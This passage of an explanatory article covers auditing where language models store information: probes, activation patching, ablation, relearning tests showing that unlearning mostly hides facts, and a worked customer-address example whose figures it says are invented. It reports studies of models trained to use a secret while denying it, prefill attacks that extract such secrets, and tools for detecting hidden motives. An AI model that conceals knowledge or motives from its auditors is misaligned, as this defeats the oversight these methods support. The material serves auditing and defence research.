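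The mug's price could be spread out in the same way, over neurons for ceramics, for shop prices and for the number 18. An owner who removed the neuron for 18 would damage every other use of that number, and the assistant might still give the right price using the remaining neurons. Gradient masks avoid some of this difficulty by keeping a subject's knowledge together from the start of training, but they can't do this for a model that is already trained.

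Readable neurons may still help people check whether a deletion worked. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of these training methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and looking at the neurons helped show how they hid it.

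## How to audit where information resides

An auditor needs different tests for the four claims. Probes can show that a fact is present in a model's activations, and patching can show that the model uses it from a particular place. Removing a part tests whether that part is necessary. If the fact can be recovered from everything that remains, it isn't stored only in that part, but failing to recover it never proves that it is.

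### Reading information with a probe

To train a probe, a researcher records a model's activations on many inputs, labels each input with the fact of interest, and fits a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, scores each label with a weighted sum of the activations. High accuracy on new inputs suggests that the activations contain the fact.

A probe that predicts a fact correctly may have learned it from its own training labels rather than from the model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the shop assistant's activations contain prices. The activations will nearly always reveal which product a sentence is about. A probe trained on ten sentences about the blue ceramic mug, all labelled "18 dollars", can memorise that pairing and label an eleventh sentence correctly, even if the assistant was never trained on prices.

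Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check on probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task. In the control task, each word got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

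| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The larger probe is slightly better at the real task, but it does almost as well when there is nothing to find. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

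Random labels are a crude control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the task they create is little like natural language, because the best model for it only memorises. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it seem the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity is therefore inconclusive, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, interprets it the same way.

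A control is more useful if it targets a shortcut that the probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predicted whether activations from a written chain of thought would work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions in the chain worked more often than those from late ones, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

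### Testing use by patching

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information at a particular place inside it, much as editing a database row tests whether the model uses that row. A researcher copies the activations at one place from a run on a source prompt into a run on a target prompt with a different answer. If the answer changes, information at that place can determine it. The two runs should differ only in the information being tested, which can be hard to arrange. When Pham and colleagues studied conflicting biographies, a source prompt about another graduate of the same university would also have brought in any other information the model had about that graduate, so they patched from the clean copy of the model, which let them use the same person in both runs.

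In the ICML workshop paper *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used both probes and patching to test whether models choose a rhyme before starting the second line of a couplet. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," for example, a model might end the next line with "night". They examined the activations at the line break in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from the line break in all three model families, and the signal was strongest in large models. But in ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

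For the patching test, Ma and Rui took the line-break activations from a version of the poem whose first line ended in "fear" and put them into the version whose first line ended in "fright". Across five pairs of prompts, they counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. At the best layer, this happened 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but it almost never happened at any layer in the other 13 models. Those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead. Patching that word in every layer at once changed the rhyme 76% of the time in Qwen3-32B and 75% in Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 1% and 2% for the line break. The rhyme information at the line break was therefore present but unused in those models.

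Patching can also miss a place that matters if it covers too few components at once. When Ma and Rui patched Gemma's attention heads at the line break one at a time, no head had a measurable effect. Patching the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word together did almost nothing, but patching the top five changed the rhyme 46% of the time, and 57% in a stricter version of the test. Pham and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 XL. Patching the best single attention layer from the clean copy changed only about 21% of answers, far fewer than patching 30 selected heads together.

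A positive result has limits too. Ma and Rui don't establish whether Gemma normally reads the rhyme from the line break or responds to it only when someone inserts it there. They used five pairs of prompts, so the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%.

Gemma-3-27B is not the only model that can take a rhyme from the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that researchers could change the rhyme there in Gemma 2 9B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), strengthening certain internal features made models with more than 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two tokens early. Those features act where the rhyme is due, so this result is compatible with Ma and Rui's. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found no sign of advance planning in small open models, but notes that a plan could exist in a form its tools miss.

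### Testing need by removing a part

If removing part of a model stops it from producing a fact, the model may depend on that part for the fact, or the removal may have damaged something else. To tell these apart, researchers can remove a random part of the same size and check whether the model can still produce other facts.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, made both comparisons. They used five methods to find the neurons responsible for passages that models had memorised almost word for word. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by the best method made the model forget 57.7% of the target passage's tokens. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons made it forget only 0.2%. But switching off the neurons chosen by the method also made the model forget 14.7% of the tokens in other memorised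 passages, so those neurons weren't specific to the target.

Nobody knows where a model keeps a passage it memorised in ordinary training, so the team also planted passages in known neurons. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. They trained a separate copy of the model on each sentence, updating only the weights of a random 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons, and then tested whether the methods could find those neurons.

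When the best method flagged 0.5% of the neurons, it found more than 80% of the planted ones in three of the four models and 68% in the fourth. But it flagged five times as many neurons as had been planted, so at least four out of five were wrong. When it flagged only 0.1%, it found about half of the planted neurons. The method behind "knowledge neurons" found between 30% and 85% of them with the longer list, depending on the model. These methods can narrow a search, but an owner who deleted every flagged neuron would also remove many that were not planted.

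### Testing exclusivity by retraining

A probe alone can't test exclusivity, because it reads only activations, and a fact may stay in the weights without showing up there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do badly on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles activations, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

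The simplest relearning test retrains a model on the removed facts and counts the training steps until it can reproduce them. Shilov and colleagues later did much the same with biology. Deeb and Roger object that this count means little alone, since the model may have learned the facts from scratch. It needs to be compared with the count for a similar model that was never trained on them. In Shilov's tests, the models trained on filtered data provided that comparison.

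Deeb and Roger split the removed facts into two sets, T and V, then retrain the model on T and test it on V. They choose the sets so that knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other. For example, learning the dates of other events doesn't reveal that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If retraining on T brings back the facts in V, the model must have had them before retraining.

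They also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning process. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about the other. In other words, if the organization had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

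In the main experiment, Deeb and Roger used three unlearning methods to try to remove facts from Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on 628 of those facts and tested it on another 157. They divided its score by the original model's score after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, this ratio was at least 88% for all three methods, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them. For invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, it was below 35% for two of the three. Unlearning may therefore look more thorough in tests that use facts learned in fine-tuning. This is a reason to be cautious about TOFU, since most models learn about its fictional authors through fine-tuning.

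The ratio also needs a floor. When Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best test-set score was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the original model scored 98%, a model with no knowledge of the birthdays would still get a ratio of about 32%, so the results below 35% may mean that almost nothing came back. Subtracting this 31.2% floor from both scores would make this clear.

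To make the test harder, the team trained a model to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. The birthdays were in the first half of the layers, and the unlearning changed only the second half, so the information was still there. The model's score on the hidden birthdays had fallen to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised its score on the rest to 83%.

A failed recovery is harder to interpret. Deeb and Roger expect their test to miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the network, since uncovering one wouldn't uncover the others. Recovery also depends on the fine-tuning settings. Against a method designed to make fine-tuning difficult, they searched many learning rates and training lengths and recovered as much of the knowledge as they did by fine-tuning the original model. An auditor who tried only one learning rate might have concluded that the knowledge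 was gone.

### Searching for planted secrets

An auditor doesn't always know what to look for. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) tested methods for this situation on models trained to use a secret while denying having it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another tailored its answers to the user's gender, and a third followed encoded instructions. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, tried to guess the secret with help from each method.

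The most successful methods relied on the model's output, without examining its internals. One was to write the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue. Another was to have the model write the user's next message, where it was less likely to keep the secret. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time for the user's gender and the encoded instructions but largely failed for the secret word.

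Even the successes depended on wording. In preliminary tests of ten openings for the gender secret, the best was right 88.0% of the time and the others 44.6% to 70.7%. Guessing would give 50%. The secret word was hard to extract partly because training had suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language worked notably better.

Tools that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. A model can refuse a direct question without recalling the secret, so its activations often don't contain the secret at that moment. As a control, the team applied the same tools to the original models, which had not yet learned any secrets. This gave the auditor no useful help, except that the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

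Planting a secret can also make it too easy to find. For an earlier draft, the team trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations in the data. The secret then left unusually strong traces in the activations, and the internal tools seemed unrealistically effective at finding the secret word.

Newer tools describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The software adds those activations to the oracle's own at placeholder tokens in its prompt, and the auditor asks a question such as "What is the secret word?" On the same planted secrets, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal tool. It found the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. On one of the three secrets, the best method that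 used only prompts still did better than the oracle. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle on activations from secret-keeping models can make it miss particular concepts.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which auditors can use without knowing the right question to ask. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. According to Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the rebuilt activations capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The missing variation could easily include a detail such as one customer's address.

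The website Noqta, citing Anthropic's research, reports that auditing agents identified a model's hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time with this tool, compared with under 3% without it. That improvement is useful for finding leads, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time, so finding nothing with the tool is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

### Auditing a customer-record store

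Suppose the mug shop keeps its customers' addresses in a database, and its assistant looks them up when someone asks about a delivery. The shop trained the assistant on old customer emails in which software had masked the addresses. A thousand customers now want their data erased, and the shop believes deleting their rows from the database is enough.

The auditor first has the shop train a second copy of the assistant on the same emails, leaving out everything about these thousand people. The results below are invented.

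1. *Read the rows.* The software logs show that the right row reached the assistant in 996 of 1,000 test conversations. The addresses are present in the channel.
2. *Swap the rows.* The auditor exchanges addresses between pairs of customers, and the assistant gives the new address for 970 of them. It uses the rows, at least when customers ask in this way.
3. *Delete the rows.* The assistant now gives the right address for three customers and the twin for two. The assistant needs the rows to answer ordinary questions. The shop would like to stop here, but shop C would have passed this test too.
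4. *Probe the activations.* The auditor trains a probe to predict which of ten delivery regions a customer lives in. On customers it hasn't trained on, it is right 14% of the time for the assistant and 13% for the twin. Both beat the 10% expected from guessing, since some surnames are more common in certain regions. This probe finds no sign of the addresses in these activations, but they could still be in the weights.
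5. *Ask in other ways.* The auditor tries 200 openings, such as the first line of a delivery note. The best one gets nine addresses from the assistant, and the best one for the twin gets seven. This rules out easy extraction with these openings and little more.
6. *Retrain.* The auditor fine-tunes both models on the addresses of 800 of the customers, then asks them to pick the other 200 customers' addresses from four options. With the first learning rate, the assistant scores 29% and the twin 28%. After a wider search, with the same settings tried on both models, the assistant scores 58% and the twin still scores 28%.

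The last result refutes exclusivity. Knowing 800 strangers' addresses doesn't reveal the other 200, as long as the auditor has kept members of the same household together. If the assistant always picks the right address when it has a copy and otherwise does as well as the twin, it has copies for about

(58 − 28) / (100 − 28) ≈ 42%

of the 200 customers. An auditor who had stopped after any earlier step, or after the first learning rate, would have given a false all-clear.

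The shop finds that its software failed to mask addresses in order confirmations. It fixes the software and trains a new assistant. It also plants 100 invented customers with unmasked addresses in the emails, to check that the test can find a copy when there is one. The auditor repeats the retraining test. On the planted customers, the new assistant scores 80% and the twin scores 27%, so the test works. On the real customers, the assistant scores 29% and the twin scores 28%.

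This is much better evidence than the shop had after step 3, but the test could still miss copied addresses. With only 200 test customers, chance could hide a true lead of almost 10 points, which would mean the assistant had copies of about 14% of the addresses. To cover all 1,000 customers, the auditor can run the test five times, leaving out a different 200 each time. If the lead stays at one point, the upper limit on the share of addresses copied falls to about 7%, which is still around 70 people.

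The planted addresses may also be easier to recover than the real ones. If each planted address appeared in 20 emails and a real one got past the software only once or twice, recovering the planted ones is only weak evidence that the test would find the real one. The auditor could plant some addresses only once to see whether the test can detect them.

Finally, the twin may have trained on some of the data it was meant to exclude. If the shop searched for the thousand customers by name, it may have missed delivery notes that identify them only by order number. Both models would then have trained on the same addresses, and comparing them would show no difference. The auditor should therefore also compare the twin's score with the score expected from guessing. With four options, 28% is reassuringly close to the 25% expected from guessing, but if both models had scored 50%, that would have suggested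 that the twin had seen the addresses too.
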